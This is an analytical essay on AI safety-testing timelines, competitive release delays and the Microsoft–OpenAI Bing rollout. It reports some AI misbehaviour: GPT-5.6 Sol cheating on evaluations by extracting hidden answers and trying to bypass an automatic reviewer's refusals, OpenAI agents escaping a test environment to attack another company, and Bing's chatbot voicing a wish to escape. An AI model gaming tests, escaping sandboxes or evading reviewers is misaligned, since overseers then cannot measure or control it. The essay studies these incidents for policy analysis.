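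### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o fourteen months later, in May 2024. In July the Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week. Three people told the newspaper that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush to meet it. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The launch was also OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for measuring catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons.

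OpenAI and the staff who complained agree that the tests took one week, but disagree about whether that was enough. An unnamed member of the preparedness team, whom OpenAI put forward, called a week sufficient but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. The staff who complained had expected the model to pass.

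The team had also prepared for the week by holding rehearsals and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This is sensible because a bad result then means the developer launches a somewhat weaker model on time, but it offers no protection against a danger that takes longer than a week to find. The team also had to warn the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

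The Post's sources blamed the rush on the launch date, but didn't say that OpenAI had chosen the date because of a rival. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing looks deliberate, though a company may pick such a date for publicity alone.

### Days or months for o3

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and the short deadlines applied to outside groups as well as staff. The model was o3, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources said the motive was to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.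 This is the most direct testimony that competition shortened testing, but all of it is anonymous.

According to Windows Central's account of the report, some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers with only a few days would have missed them, unless their methods had improved a great deal since.

Other dates for o3 give a longer testing period. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024, and *o3 oh my* quotes its president, Greg Brockman, as writing that day that safety testing was starting. OpenAI released the model almost seventeen weeks later, on 16 April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). METR had three weeks with the model, according to The Decoder. In the o3 system card, OpenAI said it ran tests throughout training and on intermediate versions, then a final automated round on the versions it was considering for launch.

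These accounts can all be true. A tester who received a nearly final version in April had days, while one who began in December had months with a model that OpenAI was still training. The disagreement is about how well tests on an unfinished version can substitute for tests on the final one. A former technical employee called it bad practice to rely on tests of unfinished versions, and OpenAI answered that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to what it released. OpenAI could settle the point by running the same tests on both versions and publishing both sets of scores. The final automated round does some of this, but only for tests that a computer can run and score. The problem predates the short testing windows, since GPT-4's outside testers never saw its final version either.

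The sources also complained that OpenAI had used only older and weaker models for a test it once promised, in which the developer deliberately trains a model on specialist material, such as virology data, to find out how dangerous it could become. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to time saved by automation. The system card published five days later mentions custom training, including a version of o3 that refuses nothing. Such a version reveals the model's existing knowledge but not how much it could gain from training on specialist material, which the promised test would have measured.

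### Reports that came late or not at all

A developer can also save time by launching a model before publishing its safety results. A late report does not necessarily mean less testing, because the tests may have been finished before launch. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. OpenAI launched Deep Research, its tool for compiling reports from the web, on 2 February 2025 and published the safety report 23 days later, a case listed in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

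Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, on 16 April. Google said the March version was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Even so, anyone with a free account could use the model within a week. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to examine.

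The delay does not show how long the developer tested in any of these cases. But because of it, customers and other developers deciding how careful to be had only the company's word in the model's first weeks. A published card can also omit a version of the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the more powerful Pro version. With GPT-5, OpenAI had argued that the two versions were the same model with a different setting, and that results for one were therefore a strong guide to the other.

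### What outside evaluators could do with their time

The time that the evaluator METR had to test OpenAI's models roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while other testers complained of cuts. In 2024 it had about ten days with the first o1 models, the predecessors of o3. It could not put a confident upper limit on their abilities, because many of their failures looked fixable with a little more work. It had three weeks with o3 in 2025, and four weeks with GPT-5 before the release that August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward.

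By 2026 time was no longer the obvious obstacle. In June METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without saying how long it had had the model. It had received the final version, another without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning, which is far more than GPT-4's testers got. It still failed to obtain a measurement it trusted. METR estimates how long a software task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time. Sol cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden answers from the test environment, that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating:

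- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR relied on other evidence, some of it supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It added that no conventional test before release can establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. More testing time would not have given METR that access, though the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have since embedded in their companies may get closer to it. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post. METR changed no conclusions at their request, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that rested on confidential information.

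### A longer wait for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also provides the clearest recent case of a developer lengthening its testing window. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it was delaying a model called Astra because it feared hackers could use the model to outpace defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release by "several weeks". OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay.

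OpenAI spent part of the wait on new tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several that the company built after it had finished training the model. One checks what the model does when an automatic reviewer forbids an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI also moved some testing ahead of internal deployment by requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely. Even so, it revised the card on 9 September to clarify the limits of its alignment tests, and on 22 September to correct health scores that were wrong because of a faulty configuration.

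| Model | Release | Testing time on record | Who gave the figure | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 6 to 8 months, including further training | OpenAI | Same day |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 1 week for catastrophic risks | Unnamed staff; OpenAI confirmed it | 87 days later |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | About 10 days for METR | Outside accounts | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Not stated | – | 22 days later |
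| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Not stated | – | None |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Days for some testers | Unnamed sources | Same day |
| | | 3 weeks for METR | The Decoder | |
| | | 17 weeks from the announced start | OpenAI | |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Not stated | – | 42 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks for METR | METR | Same day |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to partners | 6 weeks from first use by staff | Anthropic | Same day |
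| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | OpenAI | Same day |

### Competition, automation or smaller steps

The table shows one long window in 2023, some very short ones in 2024 and 2025, and several of about a month or more since then, rather than a steady fall. Few of the rows measure the same thing. GPT-4's figure covers a whole programme of work, GPT-4o's covers one set of tests, and METR's figures cover one organisation's access. "Six months to a few days" therefore compares the longest count for one model with the shortest for another. Safety testing still probably suffered, given that OpenAI itself called the week for GPT-4o squeezed.

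How much a shorter window matters depends on what it does to the tests' power to detect danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about this. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and ask how likely testers are to notice that a model has crossed a threshold on it. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere above the threshold, then

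chance of detection = 1 − e^(−r × d)

where d is how far the model has gone past the threshold and r is the sensitivity of the tests. With r and d both equal to 1, testers notice the crossing 63 percent of the time. If r falls by half they notice it 39 percent of the time, and the model has to go twice as far past the threshold before the chance is back at 63 percent. Bova and colleagues name competition between developers as one cause of weak or late testing, but they assume this and do not measure it.

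The formula doesn't include days, so automation is a serious alternative explanation for a shorter testing window. If software can run in an afternoon the tests that once took a team a month, r may stay the same while the window shrinks. Fortune (2026) reported, from OpenAI's figures, that by September 2026 the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. But that figure covers research in general and dates from more than a year after o3. The only evidence for 2025 is OpenAI's statement that automation had made testing more efficient. Automation also helps least with the slowest work, such as having biologists try to get dangerous help from a model, and with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for.

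The third possibility is that later models differed less from their predecessors, so testers could reuse old results. GPT-4 was a large step, and OpenAI had little experience of testing such a model. This would justify shorter tests for a minor update far below any danger threshold, but it is a poor defence for o3, because even a small improvement can take a model past a threshold it is already near. OpenAI wrote in o3's system card that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

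Competition probably did shorten some testing periods at OpenAI. The anonymous sources gave it as the motive for o3, the pressure to meet a fixed date for GPT-4o is well documented, and the theory above gives reason to expect both. The evidence that competition has shortened testing across the industry is much weaker, because Google and xAI have released no comparable dates and the people who talked to reporters mostly came from one company. Astra also shows that a developer under heavy competition can still wait several weeks when its own rules require stronger safeguards first.

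Better evidence would require developers to publish, for every release, the date the final weights were ready, the start and end of each test, the version each tester received, and every change to the planned launch date. None of this would reveal how their models work. Researchers could then compare testing periods that overlapped with a rival's launch with those that did not. If competition is shortening testing, the records should show developers moving launches earlier and dropping or postponing unfinished tests when a rival announces something. If smaller gains in capability are the cause, the length of testing should vary with the size of the gain, regardless of what rivals do.

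If automation is the reason testing takes fewer days, the number of test runs and hours of expert work should hold steady or rise, and users should not find more serious faults after release than they used to. Developers could also record the day testers found each serious problem. If testers stopped finding them well before launch, the testing period was probably long enough for the tests in use. If they were still finding new problems in the last week, the developer released too soon, whatever its reason. GPT-4's testers would presumably still have been finding new problems if it had launched after two months.

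## When does competition lead a developer to hold a model back?

A developer can have commercial reasons to hold a model back. The new model may take sales from an older product, it may be safer to let a rival release first, and competitors can use a released model to help build their own. To outsiders, such a delay can look the same as one made out of caution, such as OpenAI's delay of Astra to put stronger safeguards in place.

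### An old product to protect

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does. The newcomer gains all of the invention's profits, but the monopolist loses some of its old product's profits to the invention and gains only the difference. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose that, over a year, a chatbot would earn a search company 30 but reduce its search earnings by 20, and that launching it would cost 12. The company would lose 2 by launching, so it holds the chatbot back. A newcomer with no search earnings to lose would make 18 from the same chatbot. If a newcomer launches one, the search company loses the 20 whether or not it launches its own. If its own chatbot would take half the market, it would earn 15 for a cost of 12, so the company launches too.

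The search company might do better to launch before the newcomer, but only if its launch would keep the newcomer out. In that case, it would end up with 98 if it launched, compared with 100 if it waited and no newcomer appeared, or 83 if it waited and one did. It should therefore launch if it thinks the chance of a newcomer is above about 12 percent. If an early launch would keep nobody out, it loses nothing by waiting.

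Google had a large search business to protect. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported about $162 billion of revenue from search and related advertising in 2022, more than half its total. Google had described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and another, LaMDA, in May 2021, but the general public could use neither when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

At a staff meeting that December, one of the most popular questions was whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022), the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would do Google more harm because people have to trust its answers. Billions of people used its search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed one million users. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*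 reported that Google worried LaMDA would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo described a further concern, that a chatbot's errors could damage trust in Google's established products.

The executives gave reputation as their reason, and the replacement effect is an inference from Google's position. Reputation is a mixed motive, because a wrong answer can harm the person who relies on it as well as the brand.

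Google soon changed its policy. It announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bard's first advertisement contained a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The worry about accuracy was well founded, but Google went ahead without having solved the problem. Competition was the main change since November. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* described the fear that language models would take market share from Google and replace it as people's way into the internet. Once competitors posed that threat, keeping LaMDA private no longer protected search. Mollman (2023) reported that Google still told its staff in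 March that Bard was separate from search, and this separation may have limited how much one product took from the other.

*A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) models two firms that profit from waiting but are penalized for moving last. It mentions established firms that keep earning from an old product before launching its replacement. Neither firm in the model can settle on a fixed date. A firm due to move first would gain by waiting slightly longer, but if both planned to move on the same day, each would gain by moving just before the other. Both therefore pick their dates at random within a range. The model fits Google only partly, because it assumes that a rival's move can make the old product more profitable for the firm still selling it, as a shop can gain when its only competitor raises its price. ChatGPT instead threatened Google's search business.

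### Letting a rival go first

A developer that goes second can watch how the public receives the first product. In the two-developer example, the first to release earned 100 and the second 40. Suppose now that nobody knows whether the public will accept this kind of product, and that the chance of success is q. If the launch fails, the leader loses F in reputation and repairs, and the follower, having watched, never launches. Their expected earnings are:

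Leader: 100q − F(1 − q)

Follower: 40q

Leading pays more when q is above F / (60 + F). For a small company with little reputation to lose, F might be 20, and it should lead once the chance of success passes 25 percent. For a famous company with an F of 400, the threshold is 87 percent. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes Dean as saying that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", which fits this result. The famous company would profit from leading at any chance of success above 80 percent, but between 80 and 87 percent it would make more if somebody else went first.

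If both companies are famous, each may wait for the other to release first. Stańczak and Struski cite a result by Hoppe (2000) that uncertainty about a new technology can turn a preemption game, in which firms race to adopt first, into a waiting game. As the chance that adoption will be profitable falls, what a follower learns from the first adopter becomes worth more than the advantage of going first.

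Firms may also hold back when they have nothing to learn from each other. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), Helen Weeds studied two firms that can each start a research project. Success depends on chance, the value of the patent changes unpredictably, and the first firm to succeed gets the whole patent. In some conditions one firm moves early to get ahead, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. In others both firms wait longer than a single firm would, and longer than they would if they cooperated, because each knows that if it starts, the other will follow and they will be in an expensive race.

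Waiting is better than releasing first when what a follower learns is worth more than the leader's extra revenue, or when rivals would respond so fast that a lead would earn little. The first condition is more likely to hold for a new kind of product than for the next version of an existing one, because developers already know that customers want a better model. On the second, a developer in the marketplace data gains so much by being briefly ahead that even a short lead is worth having, so the short leads in AI favour waiting less than they seem to.

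Google was a follower in 2023, whatever its reasons for waiting. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT despite its mistakes, which removed much of the doubt about demand for chatbots but did not help Google make Bard's answers correct.

### Keeping a capability from rivals

A follower can learn much more from a leader's model if it can question the model directly. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which takes far less time and money than developing the same abilities independently. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic also reported that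 when it released a new model while MiniMax was still distilling Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

If copying begins within a day of release, a developer can protect its lead by keeping its best model private and selling a weaker one. How much it would gain is unclear, because Anthropic's figures count exchanges and don't measure how much those exchanges improved the rivals' models. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls that restrict their supply of chips.

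Rivals can also use a released model as a research assistant. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it tried to prevent this by limiting the model's help with one kind of work. The original passage in the system card, reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), covered requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model to make the answer worse, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

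Requests about hacking or biology, by contrast, went openly to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The announcement of Fable 5 did not mention the hidden limits, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's Silent Safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Researchers found the passage within hours and objected both to the secrecy and to the limits themselves. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether Anthropic deliberately limited the model. Academics who test the model may also be measuring Anthropic's interference, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that developers use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

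Anthropic apologised on 10 June and made the limits visible. In its apps, Fable 5 now passes these requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Customers who use the model through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have another model answer. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) pointed out that the restriction remained. Anthropic was still testing blocks on AI research when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

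Anthropic said the limits were for safety. It feared speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may lack equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. The limits could also be read as commercial. According to the same system card, they enforce an existing ban on using Claude to develop competing models, and one of the card's headings calls them "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic had also found no sign that AI was causing a sustained doubling of the company's own pace of progress. This makes the danger look less urgent, though a smaller gain could still matter to a rival.

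Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should be free to. The frontier would then stop advancing, but probably not for long, because another developer would catch up and could then go further. The rule would also help developers with weak safeguards, which Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. Howard was right, though, that the limits left Anthropic free to use the model in its own research.

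*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another LessWrong post, says the motives may be mixed and that the competitive one is legitimate too. A mixture is the most plausible explanation. But the limits applied to all Fable 5's users, however good their safeguards, which fits the commercial motive better than the stated one. Anthropic was setting up a programme to give vetted users fuller access for biology, and a similar programme for AI developers with strong safeguards would have fit its stated concern better.

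### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had also held back a whole model, the first version of Claude, before ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he thought an early release could have pushed other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes him as saying, "And then we waited, someone else did," and reports that he added that the world had probably gained a few months.

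Amodei was speaking more than three years later, but Anthropic had given a similar account at the time. Its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, said the company had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to release Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

This resembles the mutual delay in Weeds's model, in which each firm holds back for fear of starting a race. Such a delay lasts only while every firm takes part, and OpenAI ended this one about seven months after Anthropic had trained Claude. The wait therefore probably delayed the race by seven months at most. Anthropic would have needed some of that time anyway to turn Claude into a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If rivals heard how good Claude was, they may also have felt pressure to hurry while it was still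 private. Nobody can know whether releasing Claude would have caused the same rush as ChatGPT did.

By waiting, Anthropic lost a chance to lead the market. This probably mattered most in consumer apps, where users tend to stay with a product as its developer upgrades the model. It did no obvious lasting harm among the software builders on OpenRouter, since Anthropic later led that marketplace.

The commercial reasons for waiting do not explain Anthropic's delay well. Anthropic had no older product to protect, and as a little-known company it risked less from a failed launch than Google did. It might have wanted to hide Claude's abilities from rivals, but waiting meant giving up a valuable opportunity. Its stated reason is therefore more credible than a purely commercial one, although the benefit to the world may have been small.

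### Telling a commercial delay from a safety delay

A developer's explanation for a delay is weak evidence, because the same words can cover either motive. Its behaviour tells outsiders more:

| What to observe | Suggests a commercial reason | Suggests a safety reason |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the delay | A rival's launch, with the fault still there | A repair or test result that the developer specified beforehand |
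| Who is kept out | Competitors, however careful they are | Anyone likely to cause the harm |
| The developer's own use | Continues as before | Also restricted, if the model itself may misbehave |
| What the developer publishes | Little that others could check | The danger it found and how it tested the remedy |
| Effect on its earnings | The delay protects an existing product | The delay gives up sales with no obvious return |

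Google's delay looks largely commercial by the first of these observations, because a rival's launch ended it and Bard still made the kind of error that executives had warned about. Claude's delay also ended after a rival's launch, but that doesn't show whether the motive was commercial, because a developer that waits to avoid starting a race has no reason to keep waiting once another has started one. Anthropic's lost earnings are better evidence of its motive, because it gave up an early lead and had no other product that could gain from the wait. Economists call giving up earnings in this way a costly signal if a firm with other motives would not have done it.

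A developer's own use of a model is evidence of how seriously it takes some dangers but not others. If the worry is that criminals will misuse the model, letting careful staff keep using it is consistent with that worry. If the model might evade oversight or damage the systems it works on, the developer should also restrict its staff's use, as OpenAI did with Astra.

The clearest evidence of why a developer holds a model back comes from an event that removes either the commercial or the safety motive and leaves the other. ChatGPT's release was such an event for Google, because it weakened the commercial case for keeping a chatbot private without making LaMDA any more accurate. For Anthropic's limits on AI research, the equivalent would be a rival proving to an outside evaluator that its safeguards were as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic would then lose most of its safety reason for refusing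 to help that rival, but its commercial reason would be as strong as before.

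## Who sets the date when a partner sells the model?

Google and Anthropic could each hold back a chatbot because no other company was able to launch it. A developer that shares its model with a distributor gives up some of that control. The distributor may launch a product before the developer thinks the model is ready, or hold back a model the developer has already released. Microsoft has done both. In 2023 it put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, sooner than OpenAI reportedly wanted. In 2025 it made most of its cloud customers wait almost twelve weeks for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

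### Bing Chat

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020 and invested another $10 billion in 2023. GeekWire reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo in January 2023 projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

The partnership gave Microsoft early access to OpenAI's models. Most Microsoft employees had to treat the models like any outside supplier's product, but a few teams could see the code and the weights, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article that BlockTempo published in Chinese. In a paper on the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release that March. Microsoft could therefore build a product on GPT-4 while OpenAI was still improving the model.

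People in India tried the chatbot first. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft was running a public test there in November 2022, and that users had already complained of erratic behaviour in long conversations. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot called a user named Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it replied that Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid".

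OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. According to the Journal, OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice, and some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing. Employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing, as Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* also reported. Others thought Bing could learn from how people used ChatGPT.

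Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, and at first gave access to a limited number of users. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose soon published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, told him it loved him and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine. Other users got false or hostile answers. Microsoft then limited users to five turns per conversation and set a daily cap, but later relaxed these limits, according to Neowin.

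Four months after the launch, the Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 about releasing a chatbot based on an unfinished GPT-4 without training the model further. OpenAI had suggested that Microsoft move more slowly, because it would take time to reduce inaccurate and bizarre answers. The Journal did not name its sources. Microsoft told TheWrap that it did not comment on "rumors or speculation", and OpenAI did not immediately respond (*Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*).

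The report is plausible, since OpenAI spent the same weeks training GPT-4 to behave better before its own launch. But the sources already knew how Bing's launch had gone when they spoke, so they may have remembered the warning as clearer than it was. Neither company has published the warning, so outsiders can't tell how senior the people who gave it were or whether they asked for a particular delay.

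Microsoft's leaders defended the launch as a way to learn. Chief technology officer Kevin Scott told Roose that such conversations "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Chief executive Satya Nadella told Wired that Microsoft had taken time to build a "safety harness" around the model, but that "you have to align it in the world and not in some simulation". HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, reposted an Ars Technica article that covered both this answer and the Journal's report.

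Nadella had a point that laboratory tests can miss behaviour that appears only in real use, as Anthropic's 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview did. That is a good argument for a small public trial, but Microsoft had already held one in India, and users there had reported the same problem that Roose met. Microsoft could have limited the length of conversations before the launch instead of after it. Its only excuse would be that the Indian chatbot ran on a different model, as Microsoft said at first, which would make that chatbot's faults a weaker guide to Bing's.

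### The trial in India and the joint safety board

In February 2023 Microsoft said that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", Semafor reported. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, gave the New York Times a different account, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Some OpenAI employees believed that Microsoft's 2022 trial in India had used an early GPT-4, and Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft started the trial without approval from the companies' joint safety board.

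Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to OpenAI (2023), the board approved decisions "by either party" to deploy models above a certain level of capability, but had no say over training. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's procedures to 2021. According to the response, teams from both companies documented the risks they had found, how they had dealt with them, and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

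Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied Kokotajlo's account. He told the Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft later reversed the first claim and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

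Several other accounts support the claim that the joint safety board had not approved the trial. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes, in a book that *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's board of directors about the unapproved trial. Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, also found that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. Madhyamam's summary of the investigation adds that OpenAI had advised against the trial and that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it, which can both be true only if the advice came from less senior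 staff.

Witnesses discussed the Indian deployment again in court in 2026. It was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, said in testimony quoted by CryptoRank that the model posed no great risk but that the company needed safety procedures that people would reliably follow. Toner told the court that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

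Microsoft has confirmed which model it used. The trial very likely lacked the board's approval, although the accounts of this may come from the same few people and the companies have published no record of the board's decisions. Even as a small trial, it seems to have needed approval, because Microsoft's description says that reviews came before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and an experiment on members of the public is a release. Microsoft wrote that description in October 2023, however, and the rule may have been vaguer a year earlier. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first deployment eligible for the board's review, so the procedure probably failed the first time it applied.

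If Shaw's account is right and a joint body approved the February launch, OpenAI took part in approving it in about the same weeks that, according to the Journal, its staff were urging Microsoft to slow down. OpenAI may have been divided, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's account. He told the Times that the safety board learned of the Indian trial from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Even a board with the power to refuse a release won't delay one if the developer's own representatives vote for it.

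### Why a distributor may launch too soon

Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors as well as partners. Both sold access to OpenAI's models, Microsoft through its cloud service, Azure, and OpenAI directly, and some companies heard from both sales teams. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* quotes Oren Etzioni, a board member and former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who expected trouble because "they'll both be trying to make money with similar products". By August 2024 Microsoft was listing OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report, according to Laptop Mag's *The Microsoft-OpenAI "rivalry"*.

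Microsoft also had some power over OpenAI's other distributors. Many small search engines license their results from Bing. The Journal reported that when Microsoft launched the new Bing, it began to charge them much more if they added their own AI chatbot. DuckDuckGo, one of these search engines, had announced an assistant that used ChatGPT's technology, and withdrew it within weeks.

Even without such rivalry, a distributor can have reason to launch earlier than is good for the two companies together. Suppose that it can launch a product today, with a 10 percent risk of a bad failure, or in six weeks, when further training and testing will have cut the risk to 2 percent. It earns 60 from an early launch and 50 from a late one. The developer gets a fee of 20 either way. A failure costs the distributor 50 and the developer 150, because customers of the developer's other products lose confidence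 in the model. These numbers are again invented, and they give the following expected earnings:

| | Distributor | Developer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Launch in six weeks | 49 | 17 | 66 |

The distributor earns 6 more by launching now, although the two companies together would earn 6 more by waiting. In the table, an early launch brings in 10 in extra revenue, while the lower risk from waiting is worth 16 to the two companies together but only 4 to the distributor. The distributor's choice conflicts with their joint interest when the extra revenue is between 4 and 16. Below 4, the distributor would also wait, and above 16, even a single company that owned both businesses would launch now.

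Bing's early gains went mostly to Microsoft. Bing's traffic rose by about 15 percent, according to Engadget, and people downloaded its app 750,000 times in the first week. OpenAI shared the embarrassment because the press described Bing as a version of ChatGPT. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, reported that both companies were hurrying to reassure the public. But there is little sign that OpenAI lost customers. The Journal cited estimates that ChatGPT had 200 million monthly users by June. The launch may therefore have harmed the two companies very little, and the table is a better guide to what could happen with a model whose failures do serious damage.

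Microsoft's investment should also have made it more careful than the distributor in the table. Engadget put its stake in OpenAI at 49 percent. A distributor with a claim to 49 percent of the developer's earnings would get 5.9 of the 12 that the developer gains by waiting, so launching now would leave it only 0.1 better off. With a stake above half, it would do better by waiting. Microsoft launched anyway, which suggests that it expected more from an early start than the table assumes, or thought a failure less likely or less expensive. Google was about to launch a chatbot, which makes the first explanation easy to believe.

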